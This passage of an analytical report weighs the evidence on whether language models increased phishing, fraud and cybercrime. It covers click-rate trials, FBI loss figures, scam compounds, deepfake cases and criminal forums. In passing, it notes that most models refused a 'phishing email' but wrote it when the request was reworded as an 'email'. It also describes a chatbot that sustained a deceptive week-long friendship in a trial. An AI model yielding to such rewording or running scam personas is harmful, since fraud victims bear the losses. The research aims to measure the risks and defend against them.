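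The figure spread anyway. Infosecurity Magazine ran the story under the headline *Report Links ChatGPT to 1265% Rise in Phishing Emails*, and researchers were still citing the figure two years later, for example in *Send to which account?* (2025), a paper about a system that wastes scammers' time. The figure may accurately reflect what SlashNext detected, but it is poor evidence that phishing increased nearly fourteenfold and even weaker evidence that ChatGPT was the cause.

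### How much of the email AI wrote

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about ChatGPT's role. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the security company Barracuda to study hundreds of thousands of unwanted and malicious emails that it had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. They estimated that by the end of that period, AI had written at least 51% of the spam but only about 14% of the business email compromise messages.

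Spam includes a lot of unwanted advertising as well as scams, so the larger figure does not mean that AI wrote half of all phishing. DIGIT reported that the AI share of spam grew gradually until early 2024, jumped in March of that year and has gone up and down since July 2024. Business email compromise may have changed more slowly because the criminals behind it write to a few chosen people and so have less text to produce.

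These shares make SlashNext's explanation hard to accept. If ChatGPT had written all the additional messages in a 1,265% increase, it would have written about 93% of phishing emails by the third quarter of 2023. SlashNext classed 68% of the phishing emails it found as business email compromise. Hao and colleagues estimated that AI generated 14% of emails of that type a year and a half later. The two companies saw different emails, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

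The AI share also grew while APWG's counts were flat. The simplest explanation is that spammers used a model to write emails they would have sent anyway. The content of the emails supports this. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes the AI-written messages as more formal, with fewer grammatical errors, but no more urgent than those written by people. Some were reworded versions of the same message, which suggests that attackers were testing which wording got past filters or attracted more clicks. Wei Hao, the lead author, told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly improving the quality of their emails rather than changing their strategies. Shein's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (2025) reports that a co-author, Asaf Cidon, saw little reason to worry as long as AI-generated spam remained text.

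### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

All such shares depend on software that guesses whether a machine wrote a text. It makes two kinds of error. Sensitivity is the proportion of AI-written emails that it flags, and specificity is the proportion of human-written emails that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged emails are a mixture of correct detections and false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

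Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% flags 1,400 of 10,000 emails, or 14%. The true share of AI-written emails is then (0.14 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.09 / 0.75 = 12%. Those 1,200 emails would produce 960 correct flags and the other 8,800 would produce 440 false alarms, so humans would have written almost a third of the 1,400 flagged emails.

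The table shows how the result changes with specificity if sensitivity stays at 80%. These error rates are invented for illustration and are not those of Hao and colleagues.

| Flagged share | True share if specificity is 99% | If 95% | If 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 16% | 12% | 6% |
| 51% | 63% | 61% | 59% |

When few emails are AI-written, false alarms can account for much of the share a detector flags. A detector with a specificity of 86% wrongly flags 14% of human-written emails, so it could flag 14% of a sample that contained no AI-written emails. Missed emails matter more when AI-written emails are common, and the flagged share is then too low. A claim that AI writes about half of spam is therefore much less vulnerable to detector errors than a claim that it writes a seventh of business email compromise.

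Hao and colleagues could measure specificity well because almost nobody was writing emails with a language model before ChatGPT came out. Anything the detector flagged in older emails was therefore a false alarm. They ran three detectors, which all showed the same upward trend, and based their estimates on the most precise. Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody knows which models and instructions criminals use, so the researchers had to test it on AI-written emails they generated themselves.

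Detection is also likely to get harder. *Using AI signals within malicious email for attack detection and threat hunting*, by the security company Sublime Security, cites a theoretical result that the best possible detector gets worse as machine-written text becomes more like human text. A detector tuned in 2025 may miss more of the output of 2026 models, so a fall in the share of emails flagged would not prove that criminals had stopped using AI. Detectors could also wrongly flag more human-written emails if people start to write like the chatbots they use. No detector can distinguish a scam that a model invented from one that a person wrote and a model corrected.

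### Do people click more often?

The best-known experiment on whether AI makes phishing harder to resist is by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. They recruited 101 people, mostly through university flyers and mailing lists, and told them to expect "targeted marketing emails". They then randomly divided them into four groups:

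- One group received an ordinary spam message, and 12% clicked on the link.
- Human experts wrote the email for another group, and 54% clicked.
- An automated system researched each person in a third group online and wrote a personal email, with the same result of 54%.
- The remaining group received emails from the same system after a person had checked and sometimes edited them, and 56% clicked.

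The system used OpenAI's GPT-4o for research and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for writing. Its profiles of the targets were accurate and detailed enough in 88% of cases. Most models refused to write a "phishing email" but wrote the same message when the researchers asked for an "email". Doing the research and writing by hand took about 34 minutes per person. The automated system cost about four cents per email.

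The trial was too small to confirm the apparent tie between AI and human experts. With about 25 people in each group, the AI result is consistent with a true click rate anywhere between about 35% and 71%. A technical fault also changed how the link was displayed in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of the people who received those clicked, compared with about 38% for the expert emails that worked as intended. The experts had also written one message with broad academic appeal, while the AI wrote a new one for each person. The gap between 12% and 54% therefore mainly reflects the difference between crude spam and a relevant, well-made message, which people could already write in 2022.

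Participants had also told the researchers their affiliation and field of work, which made them easier to find online. They had joined the study and expected marketing emails from it, so a high click rate is unsurprising.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial with 7,741 employees of a German university. The researchers started from only an email address, searched the web for it, and had language models write a profile and then a personal message. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote personal emails to 100 people by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Everyone else received a generic email.

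| Type of email | Written by AI | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 3.7% clicked | 4.1% clicked |
| Personal | 10.0% clicked | 24.2% clicked |

AI did not improve the generic emails. Personal emails did much better, but the human author easily beat the models, despite using the same information and spending only seven minutes on each person. AI's advantage was its price of about three cents per email. A criminal is unlikely to write thousands of personal emails by hand, but could now send AI-written ones for about $30 per thousand.

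The threefold gap between personal and generic AI emails is probably larger than the true effect of personalisation. Personal emails could only go to people about whom the web search found something, while 86% of the generic emails went to people with no such information online. Among people with a public profile, between 3.3% and 7.6% of those who received generic emails clicked, depending on the subgroup. Personalising the email may therefore have come closer to doubling the click rate than tripling it. The models did worst with the people about whom they found the most information, perhaps because they paraphrased long profiles into something vague.

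Other features of the trial lowered the click rates. The university had warned staff that a phishing exercise was coming, and it trains them regularly. Czybik and colleagues also used small models that run on a single graphics processor, partly because privacy rules required it and partly because a careful criminal might do the same. In an informal test, ChatGPT produced better profiles than these models did. The stronger models of late 2026 might close some of the gap with the human author, but this trial cannot show how much.

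The result for generic emails fits earlier work. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested phishing emails that appear to come from inside the victim's own organisation, and found that AI-written and human-written ones performed about equally well. Three trials therefore support the limited conclusion that AI-written emails can match a competent template but have not clearly outperformed those written by a skilled person who knows the target.

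### From a click to a loss

In the lateral phishing experiment, 684 people were sent an AI-written email. Of these, 452 opened it, 87 clicked and 35 entered data on the fake page, so more than half of those who clicked went no further. A real criminal would face at least two more obstacles: a filter before the email arrives and login protection after the victim gives away a password.

Researchers who run phishing trials usually make sure their emails get past spam filters. Czybik and colleagues had their sender approved in advance, and Heiding and colleagues reworded their control message until mail programs stopped blocking it. Such delivery is realistic for an attacker who tests messages before sending them, but not for ordinary spam.

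The evidence on filters since 2023 is less comforting than Kapoor and Narayanan's view of them. The university's commercial security systems flagged only one of the 3,949 emails that Czybik and colleagues tested on them. However, the links in those emails led to a harmless training page, which gave the filters less to detect than a real attack would. Researchers at Teesside University sent 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4 to accounts at three providers. Yahoo blocked 90% of them, while Gmail let through 86% and Outlook 96%. But Yahoo also marked 58–66% of legitimate AI-written emails as spam, which few users would tolerate.

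Language models may help defenders too. In the study by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 97% of phishing emails with no false alarms. But they tested it on only 18 legitimate emails, so a false alarm rate of 10% could have gone unnoticed.

Even if an employee enters a password, the account may be safe because logging in can also require a code or a confirmation on a phone. Czybik and colleagues recommend this protection for all important services, together with limits on what each account can access. Criminals have responded by finding technical ways around these checks rather than by writing better emails. Microsoft reported in 2026 that Tycoon2FA, a ready-made kit for bypassing them, had partly recovered from disruption. Microsoft also saw early signs of device code phishing, in which the victim unwittingly approves the attacker's login on a genuine page.

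The criminal also has to turn access into money. Fortra, a security company that contributes to APWG's reports, found that business email compromise attacks requesting a wire transfer rose 88% in the second quarter of 2026. Much of the increase came from one gang, Scripted Sparrow, which sends fake invoices for executive coaching along with a forged conversation between the coach and a company director. Fortra also highlighted the gang's vast network of bank accounts for receiving payments, which a language model cannot supply.

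Heiding and colleagues tried to estimate phishing profits but found no credible figure for how often a click leads to a payment. They instead used rates from online marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale, depending on the industry, and assumed that each successful attack earned $136. With the same click rate throughout, their estimates for automated phishing ranged from a loss of $11 an hour to a profit of $310 an hour for a criminal who could otherwise earn an average American wage. The widely quoted conclusion that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable therefore depends heavily on a payment rate that nobody has measured. It also leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money.

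Few attackers seem to have switched from generic to personal emails. Microsoft counted about 10.7 million business email compromise attacks in the first quarter of 2026 and described them as largely low-effort, generic messages. For an attacker who does switch, a reasonable first guess is that losses would rise in proportion to the click rate, assuming every step after the click stays the same.

### Verdicts

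Phishing has so far not grown to the much larger scale that Europol and others predicted, according to the available counts. The number of attacks APWG records has stayed below its spring 2023 level, even as AI came to write much of the spam. These counts might not show an increase in emails per phishing site, and the rise in mid-2026 is worth watching, but nothing supports an increase as large as SlashNext reported.

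The prediction that phishing would improve was partly correct. As forecasters expected, spelling mistakes are no longer a reliable warning sign, and a personalised email that once took half an hour to write can now be produced for a few cents. The NCSC went too far in predicting that by 2025 everyone would find it difficult to recognise a phishing email. Nine in ten of the German university's staff did not click on even the personalised AI-written messages, although some may have ignored the email without recognising it as phishing.

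**An increase in phishing victims is unproven.** Phishing complaints to the FBI fell, and the increase in business email compromise was modest and has no established link to AI. Complaints are an imperfect count of victims, since many people report emails that did not fool them and others never report their losses. A convincing test would track phishing emails from delivery to payment and compare AI-written messages with the ones the same criminals used before. Banks, email providers and employers each hold part of the data needed.

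## How much fraud can be traced to AI?

The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints about internet crime in 2025, and 22,364 of them (2.2%) mentioned AI. Those complaints accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses, or 4.3%. Criminals probably used AI in a much larger share of fraud than that. Even so, the losses that would not have happened without AI could be less than 4.3% of the total.

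### What the AI label covers

The FBI gives each complaint one crime type, such as investment fraud, and can add the descriptor "AI related" if the complaint mentions AI. It did not record this descriptor in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend to examine yet.

| Crime type | Losses in AI-related complaints, 2025 | Share of all losses from that crime | Share of all complaints about it |
|---|---|---|---|
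| Investment fraud | $632.0 million | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| Business email compromise | $30.3 million | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Fake technical support | $19.5 million | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Romance and similar scams | $19.0 million | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Employment fraud | $12.6 million | 3.5% | 2.8% |
| Impersonating government officials | $7.1 million | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses, which helps explain why the average AI-related complaint involves about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints. Losses from investment fraud are large with or without AI, averaging about $145,000 in investment complaints that mention AI and $119,000 in all investment complaints. The FBI's breakdown by crime type is incomplete, covering only about 13,500 of the AI-related complaints and $799 million of the losses.

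The 4.3% figure is probably too low as a measure of how often criminals use AI, because victims can't tell who wrote a message and many don't know they are victims. In 2025, the FBI contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to fake cryptocurrency investments, and 78% of them had not realised it was a scam.

Some errors also inflate the count of AI fraud. Victims report fake "AI trading" schemes, and they may blame AI for the work of a skilled human. A grandfather who hears his granddaughter crying on a bad phone line can't tell a cloned voice from an actress's, and he may well have read about voice cloning in the news.

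### Losses before and after ChatGPT

Total losses reported to the FBI doubled in the three years after ChatGPT came out, but they had been growing faster before.

| Year | Reported losses | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

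Losses rose by about $3.1 billion a year in the two years before 2023, ChatGPT's first full year, and by about $3.5 billion a year from then on. This difference is too small to show when ChatGPT was released.

The slower growth doesn't prove that language models had no effect, because growth might have slowed much more without them. Measuring their effect would require knowing what losses would have been in 2025 without language models, which nobody can observe. Many other things also affect the total. Complaints involving cryptocurrency account for $11.4 billion of the 2025 losses, more than half, and the total rises when a larger share of victims report. The figures mostly cover the United States, since complaints from other countries account for only about $1.6 billion.

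Losses from particular crimes are more informative. Models that write good business English should have helped criminals with business email compromise early on, yet losses from it rose only 3% between 2023 and 2025, from $2.95 billion to $3.05 billion. Losses from investment fraud grew by 89%, from $4.6 billion to $8.6 billion, and account for about half of the increase in total losses. Many of these frauds depend on weeks of conversation with the victim, and Schneier and Raghavan expected language models to matter most in such conversations. But criminal gangs could have produced the same growth by putting more people to work on them.

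### Inside the scam compounds

Most of the investment losses, $7.2 billion in 2025, came from fake cryptocurrency investments. The FBI attributes these scams largely to organised criminal groups in Southeast Asia, which use trafficked people as forced labour. Many of the groups operate from guarded compounds with offices and dormitories.

The best evidence of how these groups use AI comes from Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Between 2022 and 2025, they interviewed 145 people who had worked for such groups. Most were trafficking survivors who had written to victims, and 30 held more senior roles, including managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The interviewees described a scam in three stages. Workers first send large numbers of messages, often pretending to have the wrong number, and drop anyone who seems poor or suspicious. They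 then spend weeks or months building a friendship or romance. Finally, senior staff take over and persuade the victim to put money into a fake trading platform. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the first two stages.

From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed in that period said workers used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and asked for a reply, or asked ChatGPT to rewrite their own drafts to sound like, for example, an upper-class professional. They also used it to translate, which let them approach people in Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese, French and other languages. Managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

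Some groups were testing a system in which one worker used a model to chat with several victims at once, but nobody described a compound that had handed the whole friendship stage over to software. The main obstacle to full automation was price, because trafficked workers still cost less than paid access to the models. The bosses also kept the final stage for their most skilled people, since one mistake there could waste weeks of work. Discussions among other fraudsters suggest limited use of AI too. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) found AI terms in 0.3% of posts and comments about fraud on the darknet forum Dread, and almost none in the communities devoted to banks and money laundering.

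Gressel and colleagues found their 34 interviewees through charities, survivor networks and contacts in the field, so the sample may not represent all compounds. Even so, the interviewees' unanimous answer is strong evidence that AI use is common. If all $7.2 billion in cryptocurrency investment losses came from groups like these, AI played some part in more than a third of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. The $7.2 billion is about eight times the losses in the AI-related complaints.

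The fact that AI played a part in a fraud does not show that the fraud depended on it. One survivor described copying and pasting from prepared scripts, and many workers would presumably go back to doing that if they lost access to ChatGPT. A victim who would have believed the script would have lost the same money. The strongest case that AI lets scammers do more is translation, because a worker who speaks no Portuguese could not otherwise hold a long conversation with a Brazilian.

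### What happens when conversation gets cheaper

Schneier and Raghavan's prediction rests on a model of scammers' costs by Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* Herley treats every person on whom a scammer spends time as a bet. Somebody who eventually pays brings a net gain G. Somebody who backs out costs the scammer C, mostly in wasted time. If a fraction d of the people who reply will pay, the average profit per reply is

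d × G − (1 − d) × C

which is above zero only if

d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of those who reply will pay, the scammer profits only when the gain from each payer is more than 99 times the cost of a failed conversation. An absurd first email helps the scammer by raising the percentage of repliers who will pay.

An invented example illustrates what a chatbot could change. Suppose a scammer can send either an absurd email or a believable one. The absurd email draws 100 replies, and 5 of those people pay. The believable one draws 2,000 replies, and 20 pay. Assume each payer always brings a net gain of $2,000.

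| Cost of a failed conversation | Profit from the absurd email | Profit from the believable email |
|---|---|---|
| $50 (a person does all the work) | $5,250 | −$59,000 |
| $25 (a chatbot halves the work) | $7,625 | −$9,500 |
| $1 (a chatbot does nearly all of it) | $9,905 | $38,020 |

At $50 per reply, the believable email loses a lot of money because 1,980 people take up the scammer's time and then pay nothing. Halving that cost raises the profit from the absurd email by 45% but creates no new victims, since the scammer still has no reason to switch to the believable one. The believable email breaks even at about $20 per reply. At $1, it earns almost four times as much as the absurd email and produces four times as many victims. A chatbot that helps a scammer may therefore do little extra harm, while one that replaces the scammer could do a great deal.

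This supports Schneier and Raghavan's reasoning, but their timing was much worse. They wrote in April 2023 that one scammer with a laptop could "now" run hundreds or thousands of scams in parallel. The workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed up to two years later were still pasting text in and out of ChatGPT. The FBI does write that AI lets investment scammers quickly generate thousands of different conversations, but its $632 million figure covers every investment complaint that mentions AI, so it doesn't show how many scams reached that scale.

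Forced labour explains part of the delay. Before ChatGPT existed, the compounds could already keep up believable stories and months of chat at low cost, because they forced people to write the messages. Schneier and Raghavan knew about these compounds and wondered whether AI would lead gangs to stop exploiting people. So far the gangs have used both AI and forced labour. Gressel and colleagues expect this to change as models get cheaper and police close down compounds, since gangs don't have to house chatbots. As an example of that police pressure, US authorities have restrained $700 million in cryptocurrency and seized 503 scam websites, according to the Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers*.

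Cheap chat also does not remove the cost of the final stage. In the example, suppose 300 of the 1,980 people who never pay reach a human specialist, who spends $100 worth of time on each before they back out. That would cut the profit from the believable email by $30,000, to about $8,000.

Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects to Herley's theory because he had no data on which emails succeed. Absurd emails might come from inexperienced scammers who copy an old format and earn very little, rather than from clever ones who are screening their victims. If so, reducing the work of conversation would still save scammers time, but it would change their choice of story less than the theory implies.

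Herley also proposed flooding scammers with fake replies. A thousand fake replies would cost the scammer in the example $50,000 if each conversation cost $50, but only $1,000 if each cost $1. By lowering that cost, automation would weaken one of the few defences that directly reduce scammers' profits.

A chatbot could also raise the success rate. Gressel and colleagues had 22 people chat on WhatsApp for a week with two partners they believed were human. One was an AI system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with added typing errors and delays. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them (about ten people) and the human partners 18% (about four). The human partners had only six hours of training and no experience as scammers. They also recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app, which may explain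 part of the gap. Installing an app is also a far smaller step than sending someone your savings. Still, the trial shows that a 2025 model could keep up a false friendship for a week, which is the part of the scam that scam compounds still gave to people.

### Cloned voices and fake video calls

Forecasters in 2023 often discussed cloned voices and deepfake video together with language models. The most famous deepfake case is the theft from Arup, a British engineering and design firm, in January 2024. An employee in its Hong Kong office joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. According to Fortune (2024), he was suspicious at first but went on to send the fraudsters $25.6 million in 15 transfers.

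The method was simpler than the result suggests. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported that, according to police, the fraudsters made the fakes from video and audio on YouTube. In The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million*, the victim recalls that the fake executive spent most of the meeting giving instructions and then hurriedly ended it, which meant the fraudsters didn't need a deepfake that could answer questions. They also used WhatsApp messages, emails and one-to-one video calls to make the story more credible, so the group call was one part of a longer deception.

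Arup was an extreme case. Hong Kong's security chief counted only three deepfake video scams there between 2023 and mid-2024, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year*. In one of the other two, a gang used face-swapping software to apply for loans worth HK$200,000, a thousandth of what Arup lost. In 2025, the FBI received 135 complaints about business email compromise that mentioned AI. The reported losses totaled $30.3 million, slightly more than Arup alone lost, and averaged about $224,000 per complaint.

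Cloned voices account for even less money. The FBI reports losses of just over $5 million in 2025 from distress scams, in which a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble. Some families may be too embarrassed to report these scams, but even ten times that amount would be a quarter of one percent of all reported losses. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 view that voice cloning is a serious threat to individual victims still holds up well. Neither the distress scams nor the Arup fraud is good evidence about language models, since the scams used synthetic voices and the Arup fraud used synthetic video and sound.

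### North Korean remote workers

Another kind of fraud targets employers. North Korea has sent thousands of people abroad to get remote IT jobs under false identities, and the FBI says their wages help pay for the country's weapons programme. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a 2026 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the workers using AI at every stage of the scheme. They edit photographs to create false identities, disguise their faces with deepfakes in video interviews, and use coding assistants to do the work of three or four jobs at once. OpenAI has confirmed that the workers used its models for coding and to prepare for interviews.

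The case for uplift is stronger here than for a phishing email. A worker who can hold four jobs with a coding assistant, but only one or two without it, brings in several times the wages. Nobody has published that comparison, however, and the total earnings are unclear. CSIS credits the operation with about $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. That can hardly be wages, because it probably includes the $1.5 billion that the FBI says North Korea stole from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit early that year.

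Complaint statistics are almost useless for measuring this fraud. The FBI identified only dozens of victim companies through complaints, and an employer who receives working code may never notice anything wrong. The FBI's employment fraud category covers people who lose money in jobs they believe are real, so the $12.6 million in AI-related employment losses may include very little of the North Korean scheme. The FBI says job applicants who fake their voices generally seem to want access to company networks rather than an immediate payment. The worst damage may come later, when some of them steal company data and demand money for it.

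### The $40 billion forecast

In 2024, the consulting firm Deloitte predicted that generative AI could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. The forecast seems to cover fraud of every kind, with AI as a reason for the growth. Its starting figure is close to the FBI's total for all internet crime in 2023, and AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, reports that Deloitte built the projection from the FBI's crime categories. AI CERTs also reports that $40 billion was the most aggressive of three scenarios. If the forecast covered only losses that victims connect to AI, those losses would have to grow 45-fold in two years, from $893 million in 2025.

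Deloitte's forecast is roughly on course if it is read as a forecast of all fraud. Its growth rate of 32% a year implies losses of $21.4 billion for 2025, and the FBI recorded $20.9 billion. Losses would have to grow by 38% a year to reach $40 billion in 2027, and at the 26% growth of 2025 they would reach about $33 billion. But even if losses reached $40 billion, that would not show that AI was responsible, because they grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, before ChatGPT could have contributed. Extending that earlier trend could have produced a higher forecast than Deloitte's without considering language models at all.

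Quartz reported Deloitte's estimate that email fraud using generative AI could cost about $11.5 billion a year by 2027 if criminals adopted the technology aggressively. In 2025, business email compromise and phishing together cost $3.3 billion, including fraud that didn't involve AI. Even if AI were involved in all such fraud by 2027, losses would have to more than triple in two years to reach Deloitte's estimate, so it will almost certainly prove far too high.

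Deloitte has since made a more cautious forecast for scams in which victims authorise the payment themselves. In its baseline scenario, US losses from these scams rise from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion by 2028, or about 16% a year. That is half the growth rate in the $40 billion forecast, but the new forecast covers a narrower set of crimes and uses complaints made to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, rather than to the FBI.

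## Did chatbots turn beginners into cybercriminals?

The UK government thought it almost certain that generative AI would let less sophisticated attackers carry out attacks they couldn't manage before. Researchers who studied criminal forums found little sign of this up to the end of 2025. Experienced programmers got useful help from chatbots, while beginners mostly kept using tools other people had made. The best evidence for the prediction comes from 2026, when several people, some with modest skills, reportedly used AI to break into companies or disrupt their services.

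### What beginners could do without AI

Long before ChatGPT, beginners could commit computer crimes without writing any code. Other hackers call them "skids" or script kiddies, because they run scripts somebody else wrote. Since the 2000s, sellers have also rented out criminal tools with customer support, a business model researchers call cybercrime-as-a-service. For example, someone who wants to knock a website offline can pay a "booter" service to flood it with traffic.

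A chatbot that writes a working attack script gives beginners little extra help if they can already get a tested one free on a forum. Hughes and colleagues also argue that coding is a small part of most cybercrime businesses, which depend more on administration, organisation and getting the money out. If they are right, models that write code removed an obstacle that had stopped few people.

### What forum users said about AI

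Hughes and colleagues looked for beginners who had used AI to get past the skill barrier. They had a language model sort 97,895 CrimeBB threads, and it labelled 106 as cases in which somebody said AI had helped them overcome a barrier. Its labels were almost always wrong, so they discarded the count and read 3,203 threads themselves: the 2,603 that the model had selected, 300 random ones and 300 spread across different topics. One researcher also went through more than 20,000 further discussions.

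Researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had learned hacking from a chatbot or built working criminal tools with one. Most people who reported success could already program, and many were describing how they used chatbots in their day jobs or hobbies. These users split tasks into small steps and noticed when the model got one wrong. One user explained that people without a basic grasp of code don't know which part has broken and struggle even to ask the chatbot to fix it. When another user posted a guide to disguising malicious software with the Chinese model DeepSeek, a more experienced member replied that a threat analyst would celebrate if attackers worked this way.

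The researchers also found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new vulnerability and no serious malicious software for sale with a language model built in. Beginners still preferred ready-made scripts. Many came to the forums partly for company and status among other hackers, which a chatbot could not give them.

AI caught on mainly in schemes that earn very little per attempt. Forum users used it to mass-produce blogs for advertising money, write e-books to sell, run fake social media accounts and chat with the targets of romance scams. People had automated much of this work before ChatGPT, and it still took a lot of editing by hand. The newer schemes typically earned a few hundred dollars a week. More volume did not always bring more money. Bloggers complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their readers, and some romance scammers thought that lonely people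 were now talking to chatbots instead.

The study's topic model, software that groups threads by subject, could not place 43.7% of the threads on six boards devoted to AI, and it needed at least ten similar threads to form a group. The charts of AI topics over time therefore leave out many threads and could miss a new technique that only a few people discuss. This affects the close reading less, because only 300 of its 3,203 threads were sampled using the topic model. The forums' bias towards low-level criminals matters less for a question about beginners than for one about organised crime, because beginners are the most likely to ask for help in public.

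Hughes and colleagues took a new sample of 175,290 threads running to 10 July 2026 and read 575 of them. From January 2026, forum users adopted Anthropic's Claude for coding in large numbers, at about the same time as ordinary software companies did. But beginners complained that they still needed considerable expertise to get anything useful out of Claude. Others announced that they had finished software with AI, then found they could not make money from it. Prices for software work on the forums were falling, people were widely advertising their AI skills, and faster coding gave nobody much of an advantage because everyone had it.

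### Where fraudsters discuss AI, and where they don't

Sundriyal and colleagues looked for mentions of AI on the darknet forum Dread. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from February 2018 to January 2026 in nine communities that discuss fraud, and sorted the communities into six stages of a fraud. They searched for 32 AI-related terms, such as "ChatGPT", "deepfake" and "WormGPT".

| Stage | What people discuss | Posts and comments | Mention AI | Share |
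|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools and malicious software | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Acquisition | Stolen card details | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Methods of fraud | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Attacks on banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Laundering the money | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

One hacking community accounts for 62% of the mentions. The two communities most directly concerned with money, one on banks and one on laundering, have eight between them. Their small size does not explain the low count, because at the average rate for all nine communities they would have had about 52. The first mention in the banking community came 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the first in the laundering community came 27 months after it.

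About 72% of the accounts posted about only one stage, so most of the people who tried out AI in the hacking community did not discuss moving stolen money. Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that AI has spread through the fraud trade without changing its structure, and that their results only partly support the idea that AI opens crime to everyone.

The table counts what people mention, which can differ a lot from what they use. Scam compound workers have little reason to post on Dread about their daily use of ChatGPT, and a money launderer who has a chatbot translate a message may not think it worth posting about. Sundriyal and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the silence reflects a real limit on AI's usefulness, a delay, or the way these people talk in semi-public places.

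### The view from more exclusive forums

Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, studied some of the better-connected criminals who don't appear on open forums. Their data came from Flare Systems, a company that monitors criminal forums and employs one of the three. Flare's search tool returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025 for a question about malicious uses of AI, and the researchers kept 163, with 2,264 messages from 21 forums. Some of these forums admit members only by invitation or after vetting. The researchers rated the technical level of discussion as high in 32% of the threads and low in 40%.

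Skilled criminals had many of the same doubts as users of open forums. About 18% of the conversations were mainly about concerns, most often that AI wrote unreliable code and could not handle complex tasks. Members also worried that AI companies would pass their chats to the police. One wrote that AI had lowered the barrier "a little bit" for scripts and phishing emails, but that good malicious software still took advanced knowledge. Ideas for using AI in scams were more promising. Members discussed rehearsing a deception with a chatbot before trying it on a company, and giving scam callers live suggestions about what to say.

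A few members did expect beginners to benefit. One with some experience called AI a huge time saver and was alarmed by what someone who could barely code might do with it, writing that "it democratises crime". An experienced person's fear about beginners is weaker evidence than a beginner's account of a successful attack would be.

Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminals were still experimenting with AI out of curiosity in the first half of 2025. They warned that some of the messages they studied may come from undercover security analysts, and that criminals may keep their most valuable methods to themselves. They selected threads about the misuse of AI, so their percentages don't show what share of criminals use it.

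The UK government also claimed that criminals were highly likely to adopt generative AI at the same pace as the general population. Whether they did seems to depend on the type of criminal. Scam compound workers were using ChatGPT daily by 2025, while members of the hacking forums in these studies were still debating whether it was any good. Coding assistants then spread on the forums in 2026, at roughly the same time as in legitimate companies. Nobody has a representative sample of criminals, so their average pace of adoption is unknown.

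### The rise and decline of WormGPT

Europol said dark AI might become a key criminal business. The best-known product, WormGPT, went on sale in March 2023. Its creator closed it that August after heavy press coverage, according to *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a report by the security company Rapid7. FraudGPT appeared in mid-2023 for a few hundred dollars a month, and many imitators followed.

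On the CrimeBB forums, most of the interest came from people asking for free access or speculating about the future of crime. Hughes and colleagues found very little discussion of what anyone had achieved with these products. Reviewers often said the products were not particularly useful and failed to write working code without expert guidance. Interest had been falling since early 2024, as forum users turned to mainstream chatbots.

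Some sellers admitted that their products offered little. The apparent developers of one widely reported product, which Hughes and colleagues do not name, wrote in 2024 that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They had built it on GPT-J 6B, a publicly available language model, and said buyers could get the same or better results from ChatGPT itself. They blamed the media for making the product sound dangerous, and it soon left the market.

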